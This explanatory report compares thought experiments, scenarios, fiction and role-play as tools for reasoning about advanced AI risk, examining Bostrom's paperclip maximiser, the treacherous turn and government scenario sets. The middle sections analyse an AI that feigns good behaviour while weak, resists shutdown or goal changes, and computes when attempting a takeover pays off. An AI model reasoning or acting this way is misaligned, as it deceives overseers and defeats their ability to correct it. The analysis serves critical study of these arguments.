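# Thought experiments, scenarios and fiction as methods for reasoning about advanced AI risk

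## What are these methods, and on what points can they be compared?

Thought experiments, scenarios, works of fiction and role-play exercises are ways of reasoning about events that have not happened. Researchers, forecasters, novelists and policy staff use them to think about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), especially superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. No one has yet observed a superintelligent machine, so people study imagined failures instead of real ones.

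### The missing sample

Most risk estimates start from counts of past events. An insurer estimates how likely a driver is to crash from the accidents of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, found no usable reference class for human extinction through AI. They suggest that the choice of data might shift a car-accident estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike wiping out humanity, though none has been recorded, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency of impacts depends on their size. With AI, the unknowns are technological progress and governance, for which no such physical model exists.

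People have nevertheless tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reject all of these because none bears on whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. Freitas Groff (2023) was more hopeful about the exercise, but the resulting probabilities of human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interpreted and combined the classes. Expert guesses vary even more. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title uses the field's slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, lists figures from 0% for the machine-learning pioneer Yann LeCun to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Statisticians also disagree about how to assign a probability to an event that has never occurred. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying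 Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), a frequentist, who bases probability on observed frequencies, may assign it zero, while a Bayesian starts from a prior belief and ends with a number above zero.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that the problem starts earlier, because analysts cannot assign a probability to a harm that no one has thought of. They sort catastrophes into those that have been observed, those imagined but not observed, and those not yet imagined. They also warn against what Nassim Taleb named the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that could happen. Imagining a case cannot supply the missing data on how often such events happen, but it can move an event out of the unimagined group and give people something definite to argue about.

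### The four methods

A thought experiment is an imagined case, specified in only a few details, used to test or illustrate a general claim. For example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the Earth into paperclip factories. The case illustrates the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal.

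The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996, revised 2023) describes a procedure that usually has four steps. The thinker imagines a situation, lets it run or intervenes in it, sees what happens, and draws a conclusion. One of the entry's examples comes from the Roman poet Lucretius, who imagined someone throwing a spear at the supposed edge of space. If the spear flies on, there is no edge there. If it bounces back, it must have hit a wall, which must itself be in space. Lucretius concluded that space has no edge in either case and is therefore infinite.

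Lucretius's argument fails at the last of its four steps, where he moves from "has no edge" to "is infinite". A circle is a one-dimensional space of finite length, yet a traveller going round it never comes to an edge, and the universe might be a three-dimensional version of this. A reader with no concept of a finite space without edges would have had great trouble noticing the mistake. The argument is appealing because the reader seems to learn something about the whole universe without instruments or a journey. Bokulich and Frappier's *On the Identity of Thought Experiments* traces the spear to an earlier version from the fourth century BC, in which Archytas imagined a hand at the edge of the universe.

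A scenario is a structured account of how events could unfold from stated starting conditions, usually with dates and several actors. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, follows AI companies and governments through a few years of accelerating progress. The project offered it as a best guess, which makes it a scenario forecast.

That last use of the word is not the traditional one. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) searched the literature on scenario planning for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are", found 405 passages, and kept 77 real definitions, in which the word "future" appeared 85 times. Its composite definition describes a story about a possible and plausible future, shaped by outside forces, which planners prepare as one of a set of differing alternatives. EFRAG, a European advisory body on company reporting, states in its glossary that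 scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". Publishing a single dated future as a best guess departs from both definitions.

Fiction covers novels, short stories, films and television, whose makers mainly have to satisfy an audience. In the *Terminator* films, a military computer network called Skynet starts a nuclear war against humanity, and its machines then hunt the survivors.

In a role-play exercise, people act as companies, governments or AI systems, and their choices produce the story. In the game Intelligence Rising, players act as leaders of states and AI firms and decide what those leaders would do as AI improves and their rivals react. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes the game's early development, which took two years and more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants. The quality of the story depends on who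 plays. According to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), the players, mostly Americans and Europeans, were much more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones, and their confidence was no clear sign of accuracy.

### Where the methods overlap

These definitions fit typical cases, but many works fall between them. Levy (2024), in *Thought Experiments Repositioned*, calls thought experiments "mini-fictions", short stories that ask the reader to imagine something whether or not it is true. Levy adds that they also involve a concrete judgement about the case and the freedom to change one feature to see whether the judgement changes too. The philosopher John Norton goes further and holds, in Bokulich and Frappier's summary, that a thought experiment is only an argument presented as a story.

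Scenarios have been close to fiction from the start. Herman Kahn, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, took the word from film. By one account that Spaniol and Rowland repeat, the humorist Leo Rosten suggested it because "screenplay" did not sound dignified enough, and Kahn liked its emphasis on storytelling. Spaniol and Rowland call scenarios "necessarily fiction". Some fiction is also close to scenario work. Carpenter and colleagues report that cybersecurity specialists recommend *Ghost Fleet*, a novel about a future war whose authors consulted widely on military technology. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) treats speculative fiction as an extended thought experiment shared by a whole society, but only as a source of ideas that need support from other evidence. Games also draw on the other forms. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a review of how computing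 researchers use scenarios, includes a project that used them in a role-playing game to help software developers spot security threats.

Some researchers dislike this blurring. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues, 2026) cautions designers against grouping thought experiments with design fiction and similar speculative methods. It argues that speculative work builds a world, often to provoke, while a thought experiment starts from a case with the relevant features, however unlikely, and proceeds only by deduction. This is a fair account of two different purposes, but readers cannot always tell the purpose from the text, and if they mistake it, they apply the wrong test. For example, someone who objects that no company would put a superintelligence in charge of paperclips is treating Bostrom's thought experiment as a forecast, and someone who checks *AI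 2027* only for internal consistency is treating a forecast as a thought experiment.

### Avin's survey

*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin 2024, a chapter reprinted from a January 2019 paper) sorts the available tools by who makes the account and how much the audience takes part. It covers opinion surveys and trend data as well as imagined cases.

| Tool | Supply, in Avin's judgement | Advantage | Limitation |
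|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional narratives | Overly abundant | Unbridled imagination | Lack of realism and accountability |
| Single-discipline studies | Growing rapidly | Depth on facts and arguments | Poor predictive power |
| Surveys | A few key studies | Snapshot of current beliefs | Hard to design, poor predictive power |
| Interdisciplinary studies | Few, growing rapidly | Whole view of a complex topic | Groupthink, difficulty of setting the scope |
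| Evidence synthesis | Few | Broad evidence, with policy in mind | Slow, and the evidence changes quickly |
| Extrapolation of data trends | A few hubs | Measurements that few people dispute | Trends can bend or break |
| Participatory workshops | None on long-term AI | Legitimacy as a guide to policy | Participants' time is hard to get |
| Interactive fiction | Several, few of them realistic | Players can explore alternatives | The faults of fiction, plus small budgets |
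| Role-play scenarios | Few | Stakeholders explore futures together | Depends on expertise and facilitation |

The table has no row for thought experiments, so the imagined paperclip-making machine falls under two headings. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which discusses it, is listed as philosophy among the single-discipline studies. *Universal Paperclips*, a 2017 video game based on it, is listed as interactive fiction. Written scenarios have no row either, and scenario planning appears mainly as the forerunner of the workshops.

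Avin found no tool strictly better than the rest and recommended a more balanced mix, with more realistic role-play that draws on data and on the other tools. Avin has an interest in this recommendation, having later helped build Intelligence Rising, and that work has also made the table's entry for role-play out of date. According to the abstract of the original paper, *Exploring artificial intelligence futures* (2019), no tool reliably predicts the future of AI, but several can widen the range of futures that people consider and so reduce surprises.

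### Four points of comparison

Avin's headings help someone choose a tool for a project. Four questions help in judging what a reader may conclude from an imagined case: how specific is the account, could anything show that it is wrong, how strongly does it persuade, and can it represent a system of many actors?

Specificity is how much an account specifies about who does what, where, when and by what means. Carpenter and colleagues reprint an extreme example from outside AI, in which a US government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb in Atlanta. The request gave the street corner, the time (11 a.m. on 19 September 2023), the 100 pounds of TNT, the 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium and the wind direction. Remarks such as "AI could end in catastrophe" are at the low end, since they fit almost any course of events. An account can also be specific in only one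 respect. Bostrom's case defines the machine's goal exactly but gives no year, country or company.

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. A forecast that a named capability will exist by the end of a given year is easy to falsify, because anyone can check it on that date. A warning that AI will some day turn on its makers is hard to falsify, because it could still come true after any number of years without such an event. Detail alone does not make a claim falsifiable. *Terminator 2* dates its nuclear war to 29 August 1997, but no one took the absence of war that day as a refutation, because the film-makers had not claimed that it would happen.

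Putting a number on a forecast does not guarantee that it can be tested either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, one who always gives the true probability of an event and one who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second overstates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand. Yet an examiner would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of ranking the better forecaster first under one standard scoring rule, the logarithmic score, and a trillion under another, the Brier score. A good record on everyday questions is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster's estimate of extinction risk is accurate.

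Persuasive effect is how much an account changes what people believe or do, whether or not the account is right. It is high if people who have read, watched or played the account come away with measurably different beliefs from similar people who have not, and low if their beliefs stay the same. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had little persuasive effect. Over several months, AI experts and experienced forecasters were offered money to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the forecasters' was 0.38%.

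A thought experiment can be convincing even if its conclusion is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two versions of the same story. Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has only ever seen black, white and grey. When she is shown a red tomato, she seems to learn something new, so Jackson concluded that there must be more to experience than physical facts. In Daniel Dennett's version, Mary is shown a bright blue banana. She spots the trick at once, because knowing every physical fact about colour includes knowing how a yellow banana would look, so she learns nothing new. Many readers find each version convincing on its own, but the two conclusions cannot both be true.

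The power to represent systemic behaviour matters because some harm arises from the interaction of many people, firms, states and AI systems, with no single one at fault. This report calls such harm systemic risk. Carpenter and colleagues open with a line from the science-fiction writer Frederik Pohl, that a good story should predict the traffic jam and not just the car. A jam can form even when every driver is sensible and every car works. An account scores high on this point if its actors have their own aims and respond to one another, so that the reader can follow how, say, two AI companies each cut their safety testing for fear that the other will. It scores low if it includes only one machine and its makers, and the rest of the world doesn't react.

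Looking at one case at a time can also hide harm that arises from the number of cases. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* notes that the chance of a single exchange with an AI system causing harm may be tiny, while the chance that some exchange does so during the year is much higher. If one exchange in a million is harmful, a billion exchanges would include about a thousand harmful ones. This is simpler than a traffic jam because the harmful exchanges need not affect one another, but a story about one user and one machine leaves out both problems.

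## What do the paperclip maximiser and the treacherous turn show?

In its 2003 version, Bostrom's paperclip maximiser takes up only two brief passages of *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The paper surveys the prospects of superintelligence in a few pages, and Bostrom described the result as a "cartoonish sketch".

The first passage illustrates that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that wants only to serve humanity, or one particular person, and has no wish to revolt. The paperclip maximiser, by contrast, would resist any attempt to change its goal. Near the end of the paper, Bostrom uses the paperclips again as an example of a design error. Well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in the goal system, and the factories eventually spread beyond the Earth to "increasing portions of space". Bostrom does not say what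 the mistake is, how the machine gets the steel, or whether anyone tries to stop it.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom put the paperclip maximiser in charge of a factory and included it in a classification of AI failures. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, a failure is malignant if it involves human extinction. One type is perverse instantiation, in which the AI satisfies its instructions in a destructive way that no one foresaw. For example, an AI told to make people smile might alter their facial muscles instead of making them happy. The paperclip maximiser is an example of another type, infrastructure profusion, in which an AI turns most resources into equipment for reaching its goal, to the detriment of humans.

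The book also argues that asking for a fixed number of paperclips would not remove the danger. An AI whose only goal is to make ten would still have a reason to continue after the tenth, because it can always become a little more certain that it has made ten. It might build better sensors and count again, and since it values nothing else, it has no reason to leave any resources for people.

### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

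Bostrom gave the reasoning behind the case in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), published between these two versions. The paper uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. The orthogonality thesis is that nearly every combination of intelligence level and final goal is a possible agent. There are a few exceptions, since a very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

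People who reject the thesis often suppose that a sufficiently intelligent being would find out what is right and then do it. David Hume held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, which would mean that knowing what is right is not enough. But the thesis does not depend on Hume's view, because it concerns only skill at planning. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future normally, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit argued that this preference is irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner. Similarly, a machine could be indifferent to every moral reason and still be very good at making paperclips.

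According to a footnote in the paper, the thesis concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goal are logically possible, and does not imply that any of them would be easy to build.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reasons to seek the same means, such as resources and continued existence. An AI that counts the grains of sand on a beach and an AI that calculates digits of pi can both do more for their goals if they still exist tomorrow, so both have a reason to avoid shutdown, even if neither values its existence for its own sake. A paperclip AI also has a reason to stop its programmers from changing its goal to making stamps, because it can expect the change to lead to fewer paperclips. Bostrom lists exceptions, such as an agent that might adopt the goal of keeping its promises if others could inspect its goals and would deal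 only with agents that had this one. The thesis therefore describes reasons that many agents would have in many situations, and other reasons can outweigh them.

### The paperclip case as an argument

Adding these two claims turns the story into an argument with six premises. The labels mark each premise as either supported by the story and the reasoning behind it or only assumed.

1. A superintelligence could have making paperclips as its only final goal. (Supported, by orthogonality.)
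2. Someone builds a superintelligence with that single goal, and the goal stays fixed. (Assumed.)
3. However many paperclips there are, more of them, or more certainty about them, would serve the goal better. (Supported, by the content of the goal.)
4. Matter, energy and freedom from interference all help in making paperclips. People use matter and energy, and they might interfere. (Supported, by instrumental convergence.)
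5. The system is powerful enough to take over the Earth's resources. (Assumed.)
6. No person, state or other AI system can stop it. (Assumed.)

Conclusion: the system converts the Earth into paperclip factories, and humanity does not survive.

Bostrom gives some support for the assumed premises elsewhere. To defend the fixed goal, he compares a superintelligence to a true friend, who would not choose to become someone who wants to hurt you. But he applies this argument only to a system with "a definite, declarative goal-structure" and an identifiable top goal, and admits that humans may not have one. On power and rivals, he says that the first superintelligence would "quite possibly" be unrivalled. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the wider argument and fills this gap with an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves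 its own intelligence, becomes better at improving it, and soon far surpasses people. The paperclip story gives no evidence that technology will develop this way.

### The treacherous turn

The paperclip story leaves out the period in which people could have noticed the problem. Bostrom's other famous case, the treacherous turn, covers that period. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from his 2014 book, begins with a driverless truck crashing and a military drone firing at civilians. Investigators blame errors of judgement by the AI systems, engineers make the systems smarter, and accidents become rarer. People conclude, from real data, that smarter AIs are safer.

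A research team then develops a far more general AI inside a sandbox, a closed environment for testing. The AI behaves better as it becomes more intelligent. By now the pessimists have been wrong many times, large industries depend on AI, and the test results are excellent, so the team lets the AI out. It had cooperated while it was weak, and once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning.

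The argument has two conclusions, one of them much more modest than the other.

1. The AI's final goal conflicts with what its makers want. (Assumed.)
2. The AI understands that its makers would change it or shut it down if they noticed this while it was weak. (Assumed.)
3. An AI in that position usually serves its goal better by behaving well until it is strong. (Supported.)
4. The makers can judge its goal only from its behaviour. (Assumed.)
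5. So good behaviour while the AI is weak does not show that it shares its makers' aims. (First conclusion.)
6. The AI later becomes strong enough to overcome any resistance. (Assumed.)
7. So it turns against its makers. (Second conclusion.)

The first conclusion requires only that the makers cannot rule out an AI of this kind, while the second requires that they have built one.

Bostrom warns against reading the treacherous turn too narrowly, and gives two variants. In the first, an AI expects that if it malfunctions in some reassuring way, its makers will place more trust in a successor with a similar goal, so it might let them shut it down. In the second, an AI has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. For a long time it gives good answers and earns money because it has no better way to please the sponsor, until it becomes intelligent enough to think of putting electrodes in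 the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. This AI need not have deceived anyone before it had the idea. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines the treacherous turn broadly enough to include the second variant, as a case where a system appears aligned in training and reveals different priorities once people deploy it with sufficient capability.

A small calculation shows how behaviour can change suddenly while the goal stays the same. Suppose that an AI can either comply or attempt a takeover. By the standard of its own goal, complying is worth C, winning is worth W, and getting caught is worth L. If its chance of success is p, the attempt is worth pW + (1 − p)L on average. This is more than C when

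p > (C − L) / (W − L).

Suppose complying is worth 20 to the AI, getting caught 0 and winning 100. The threshold for the chance of success is then 20/100, or 0.2. If the AI has a 10% chance of success, turning is worth 10 on average, so it complies. If it has a 30% chance, turning is worth 30, so it turns. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, explains the threshold in terms of power. A weak agent gets most from trade and cooperation, while a strong one can take what it wants by force and resist shutdown.

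In the formula, the threshold rises if complying is worth more to the AI or getting caught is worth less. If complying were worth 60 instead of 20, the AI would need a 60% chance of success before it turned. It would need the same chance if complying were still worth 20 but getting caught were worth −100. If the AI values compliance more than victory, the threshold is above 100% and it never turns.

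An AI might be able to wait, but the basic calculation assumes that it must act now or never. Suppose that it has a 30% chance of success today but expects a 90% chance next year. Complying for now is worth about 90, because it keeps the better opportunity open, so the AI goes on behaving well. A patient AI could keep passing its tests long after its chances exceeded 20%. But an AI that expected its makers to replace it next month would have a reason to act early, even at poor odds.

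### Is a thought experiment only an argument?

Rewriting a story as premises is fair only if the story supports its conclusion no better than its argument does, and philosophers of science disagree about whether this is so. Norton, in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, argues that a story justifies its conclusion exactly as well as its underlying argument does, because pure thought cannot produce knowledge of the world and can only transform what people already know.

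One of Norton's examples is a spinning disk that Einstein imagined in about 1912. According to special relativity, a moving rod shrinks in the direction of its motion. Rods laid along the rim of the disk shrink, so more of them fit around it, while rods laid along the radius keep their length. Someone measuring the disk would find a circumference of more than π times the diameter, so the disk's geometry is not Euclidean. Norton rewrites this as four premises and two conclusions without losing any of the reasoning.

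Brown's *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism* takes the contrary view and relies mainly on an example from Galileo. Aristotle taught that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones. Galileo imagined a musket ball tied to a cannonball. The pair is heavier than the cannonball alone, so it should fall faster, but the slower musket ball should also hold the cannonball back, so the pair should fall more slowly. It cannot do both, so Aristotle was wrong, and it seems obvious that all bodies fall at the same speed. Brown points out that Galileo used no new data. The result is not a truth of logic either, because bodies might have fallen at speeds that depended on their colour, and tying two red things together does not make a redder thing, so the same contradiction would not arise. Brown concludes that people can sometimes perceive a law of nature with the mind's eye, though they can be mistaken.

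Brown also denies that rewriting every thought experiment as an argument would prove Norton right. He points out that people can see which of two men is bigger. If someone showed that the bigger man always contained more molecules, it would not follow that people judge size by counting molecules. Norton replies that everyone knows when eyesight is unreliable, for instance in poor light, but no one knows when the inner perception Brown describes is unreliable. Brown accepts that critics of Norton's view bear the burden of proof. According to a journal's *Introduction* (2018) to the subject, neither Brown nor Norton has persuaded other philosophers.

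The dispute matters less for the AI cases than for physics. Brown claims direct insight into nature for only a few thought experiments, such as Galileo's, which destroy one theory and establish another. Bostrom's cases do not do this, because the idea of a kind or trustworthy superintelligence involves no contradiction. Even someone who agrees with Brown about Galileo should therefore judge these two cases by their premises.

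### Looking for the opposite case

Norton proposes testing any theory of thought experiments by looking for a second thought experiment that is just as convincing as the first but leads to the opposite result. This test is also useful for judging a single thought experiment. In 1919 Joseph Petzold offered such a counterpart to Einstein's disk. He suggested treating the disk as nested rings, each of which shrinks along its circumference, so that the disk's circumference is less than π times its diameter. At least one of the two arguments must contain a false premise or a bad step, and Norton asks for an explanation of where it went wrong. The opposite case does not have to be proved, or even very plausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a defence lawyer's alternative account of the evidence, which only needs to create reasonable doubt.

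In the same paper as the paperclip maximiser, Bostrom described a superintelligence whose only goal is to serve humanity. It is as easy to imagine as the paperclip maximiser, and it would keep its goal for the same reason, since becoming unfriendly would make it worse at serving people. If the paperclip story showed that a superintelligence will be dangerous, this one would show that it will be safe. The two differ at premise 2, the goal that someone actually builds in, and neither story contains any evidence about that. Premise 1 is unaffected, because one coherent example, such as the paperclip maximiser, is enough to establish that high intelligence does not by itself guarantee good aims.

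In the opposite case to the treacherous turn, an AI behaves well while weak because it wants what its makers want, and it continues to behave well once it is strong. In the sandbox, this loyal AI is indistinguishable from a treacherous one. The loyal case therefore defeats the prediction that an AI will turn, but it supports the more modest conclusion that good behaviour in the sandbox is not evidence of loyalty. Suppose the team starts out believing there is a 10% chance that its AI is treacherous. If treacherous and loyal AIs pass every test equally often, the team should still put the chance at 10% after a thousand passes.

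A different opposite case casts doubt on even that conclusion. In it, an AI has a bad goal and poor judgement. It believes its chance of success is 30% when it is really 2%, so it attempts a takeover far too early and almost certainly fails, and its makers learn what it wanted. Given its false belief, the attempt was quite reasonable by the calculation above. If half of all treacherous AIs gave themselves away like this during testing, a pass would reduce the probability that an AI is treacherous from 10% to about 5%. The treacherous turn therefore establishes that good behaviour may be uninformative about an AI's goal. How uninformative depends on how well real systems can conceal their aims, which researchers have begun to test.

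Bostrom (2014) opens with an animal story, *The unfinished fable of the sparrows*, that can be treated in the same way. A flock decides to find an owl chick that will grow up to help build nests and watch for the cat. A sparrow called Scronkfinkle asks whether they should first learn to tame owls. The elder, Pastus, answers that finding an egg will be hard enough, and the flock flies off to search. Two or three sparrows stay behind to work on taming, and find it very difficult without an owl to practise on.

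Readers recognise the danger in this story because they already know about owls, but no one has comparable knowledge of superintelligence. It is just as easy to write an opposite fable about wolves, which people turned into dogs by living with them, without a theory of taming. That fable offers limited reassurance about superintelligence, because a wolf that went wrong could kill only a few people, and the others could try again. The sparrows do illustrate a problem of timing well, since people who try to work out how to control something powerful before it arrives have nothing to practise on, but waiting until it arrives may be too late.

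### Objections and replies

A paperclip maximiser could understand what its programmers wanted without caring about it, just as a confidence trickster may understand his victim's wishes perfectly. The most common objection to the paperclip case is that a machine clever enough to take over the world would surely know that no one wanted the result. *Superintelligence 12* gives Bostrom's reply, which is that the machine would know, but its goal is to do what the programmers specified, not what they meant.

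The reply works against anyone who infers that a system will care about our values because it understands them. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, does not believe that a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values". That claim about caring needs a separate argument, and there could be one. A commenter in the reading group suggested asking for ten paperclips "without killing people or otherwise disturbing or destroying the world", and argued that if designers can put "ten paperclips" into the machine's goal, they can put in the rest too. In 2003 Bostrom likewise proposed asking a superintelligence to work out the real intention behind a request. The disagreement is then an engineering one, about whether the methods that make a system understand people can also make it act on that understanding. Orthogonality is compatible with both outcomes,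 so it can't settle the question.

The psychologist Steven Pinker raises a different objection in a passage reprinted in *Superintelligence 12*. He thinks that stories of conquering machines project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, when being smart is not the same as wanting something. That distinction is close to the orthogonality thesis, so Pinker and Bostrom agree more than they appear to. But the paperclip maximiser takes control of resources because they are useful for making paperclips, not because it has an urge to dominate anyone, and Pinker's objection does not address that reasoning.

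A more serious difficulty is the assumption of a single fixed goal. Bostrom wrote of programmers designing a goal system, but developers of today's AI models don't write a goal into them. They adjust an enormous number of numerical settings until the model's outputs score well, and the result may be a collection of habits and partial aims that depend on the situation. Some members of the reading group made a similar point about people, who usually settle for an option that is good enough, as the economist Herbert Simon observed. One of them demanded an end to paperclip maximisers. Another answered that someone who writes a mind from scratch, and understands what they are doing, can give it one goal. That may be true, but nobody builds neural networks that way.

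This objection weakens the paperclip case considerably, because a system with several competing aims has less reason to convert everything into one product. It weakens the general idea of instrumental convergence less, since people have many goals, often inconsistent ones, and most people still want money. The treacherous turn also requires only an aim that conflicts with the makers' wishes and lasts long enough for the AI to plan around it, rather than a single permanent goal.

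In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) grant that a hostile superintelligence is possible and would be terrible, but deny that this alone is a reason for much concern. In an hour, a group of friends could think of many horrible ways for humanity to die out, and most would deserve little attention. It is logically possible, for example, that a black hole could suddenly form at the centre of the Earth. They think Bostrom's speculations rely heavily on this kind of logical possibility.

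This criticism adds nothing new about the orthogonality thesis, since Bostrom's own footnote already restricts the thesis to logical possibility. It is a good criticism of anyone who infers a high probability of disaster from the paperclip story. The comparison with the black hole is weaker, because several companies are trying to build superintelligence and no one is trying to make a black hole inside the Earth. The paperclips also stand for a very large class of goals, so the danger does not depend on anyone choosing that one. These are reasons to take the possibility seriously, but they come from facts about the world that are not in the story.

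Bostrom argued in a 2003 paper that the stakes justified serious thought even if superintelligence had only a small chance of arriving soon. The paper concluded that people would probably minimise the overall risk by building superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care, because it could protect them from other dangers such as advanced nanotechnology.

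## How are scenarios built, and what is each kind for?

Scenario planning grew out of the research on nuclear war that Herman Kahn did at RAND from 1947. Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* explains that this work called for theory over experience because no one had fought such a war. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) describes how the technique moved from thermonuclear defence projects into corporate planning in the late 1960s. Its best-known corporate user was the oil company Shell, where Pierre Wack led the early work. Wack (1985) wrote in *Scenarios* that forecasts had worked reasonably well for planning in the stable 1950s and 1960s, but that forecasting errors had since become more frequent and sometimes enormous. Shell (2024) credits Wack's team with preparing its managers for the oil crisis of the 1970s, because they "had already imagined it".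 This is Shell's account of its own success, and it does not compare Shell with similar firms that had no scenarios.

*Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) excludes both predictions and preferences from scenarios. Writers on AI have dropped the restriction on preferences too. Plan A, a later scenario from the organisation behind *AI 2027*, describes the future its authors want.

### Exploratory scenarios

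An exploratory set describes several differing futures and makes no claim about which will happen. It is meant to help people choose policies when they cannot tell which future they will face. Planners usually build one in six steps:

1. Choose the question, the date by which it matters, and who will use the answer.
2. List the driving forces that could change the answer.
3. Pick the forces that are both important and very uncertain.
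4. Combine their possible outcomes, and discard the combinations that make no sense.
5. Write each remaining combination as a story.
6. Look for policies that hold up in all of the stories.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, followed roughly this procedure between August 2024 and April 2025. Its team listed 25 factors, from a public backlash to a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, and kept nine. They dropped factors that matter mainly through their effect on others, such as a backlash, which makes a treaty on AI more likely. They also dropped factors that mostly follow from others, such as job losses, which depend on what AI systems can do. They defined each of the nine to be either true or false. For example, there is a "clear front-runner" if one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors. This gives 2⁹, or 512, possible combinations.

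The team narrowed these down by considering factors two or three at a time. This saves work because ruling out one pair of values removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. Some exclusions follow from the definitions. An American company cannot be a year ahead of every competitor while the United States is less than a year ahead of China. Other exclusions rest on political judgement. The team excluded an arms race between the two countries in scenarios where AI cannot yet greatly speed up AI research, because they thought governments would not then treat AI as a security priority. But governments might race because they expect that speed-up, so this exclusion may have removed a real possibility.

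The team also left out futures in which anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows. They did this "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse matters more to policymakers. Readers therefore cannot treat the share of good or bad endings in the set as a probability.

Twenty experts commented on the drafts, none of them directly from industry. Two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, were writing *AI 2027* at the time, and the team used that project's projections of computing power as an upper bound for its own. Any resemblance between the Centre's fastest scenario and *AI 2027* is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

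*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) gives its five scenarios approximate positions on a map, with the speed of AI progress on the vertical axis and the concentration of development on the horizontal axis. In Plateau, AI reaches technical limits and settles into narrow uses. In Big AI, a few companies dominate with capable AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. In Diplomacy, a major AI incident slows development. Arms Race involves state-backed competition between the US and China, and in Take-off, AI rapidly improves itself. The computing power used for the largest training run initially grows about 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off.

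Each scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has two endings. In Plateau, a fictional company called FrontierAI begins 2027 with a training run five times larger than any before it. In one ending, A Bright Winter, the new system is only slightly better, AI shares collapse, and by 2029 cheap, widely available AI is an ordinary part of life. In the other, Decentralised Mayhem, the run succeeds. A rival releases a comparable model for anyone to download, outsiders strip away its safeguards by December 2027, and criminals use it to attack shops, logistics networks and local governments.

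A government can test a policy against both endings. Running public services on downloadable models looks sensible in A Bright Winter and risky in Decentralised Mayhem. Spending on cyber defence helps in both, because cybercrime rises even in the happier one, and planners call such a policy robust.

### The UK government's scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) applies a similar method to all of British policy. Officials made the first version in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They started from five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gave 32 combinations. They then cut these to 13 and had the experts vote for the five most diverse and informative.

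The update of June 2026 uses six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5:

- capability, or how far AI improves
- distribution, or how many companies and countries compete at the frontier and who can use their systems
- security, or whether AI stays under control and how well criminals and hostile states exploit it
- adoption, or how widely people use AI and how much autonomy they give it
- labour displacement, or how far AI replaces workers instead of helping them
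- global cooperation

Each scale runs between plausible extremes for 2030. Even a 1 for capability means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. The Slow Burn scenario scores 1 for capability, adoption and labour displacement, 3 for distribution and cooperation, and 4 for security.

| Scenario | AI compared with people by 2030 | Work | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better at a minority of cognitive tasks | Losses limited to some sectors and roles | Most harms contained |
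| Open Frontier | Better at a minority of cognitive tasks | Considerable losses | Widespread malicious use |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | Many new jobs and an economic boom | Mostly secure, under international standards |
| Transformation Economy | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | Widespread losses, with profits going abroad | Generally safe |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Widespread losses | AI systems with concealed goals run critical infrastructure |

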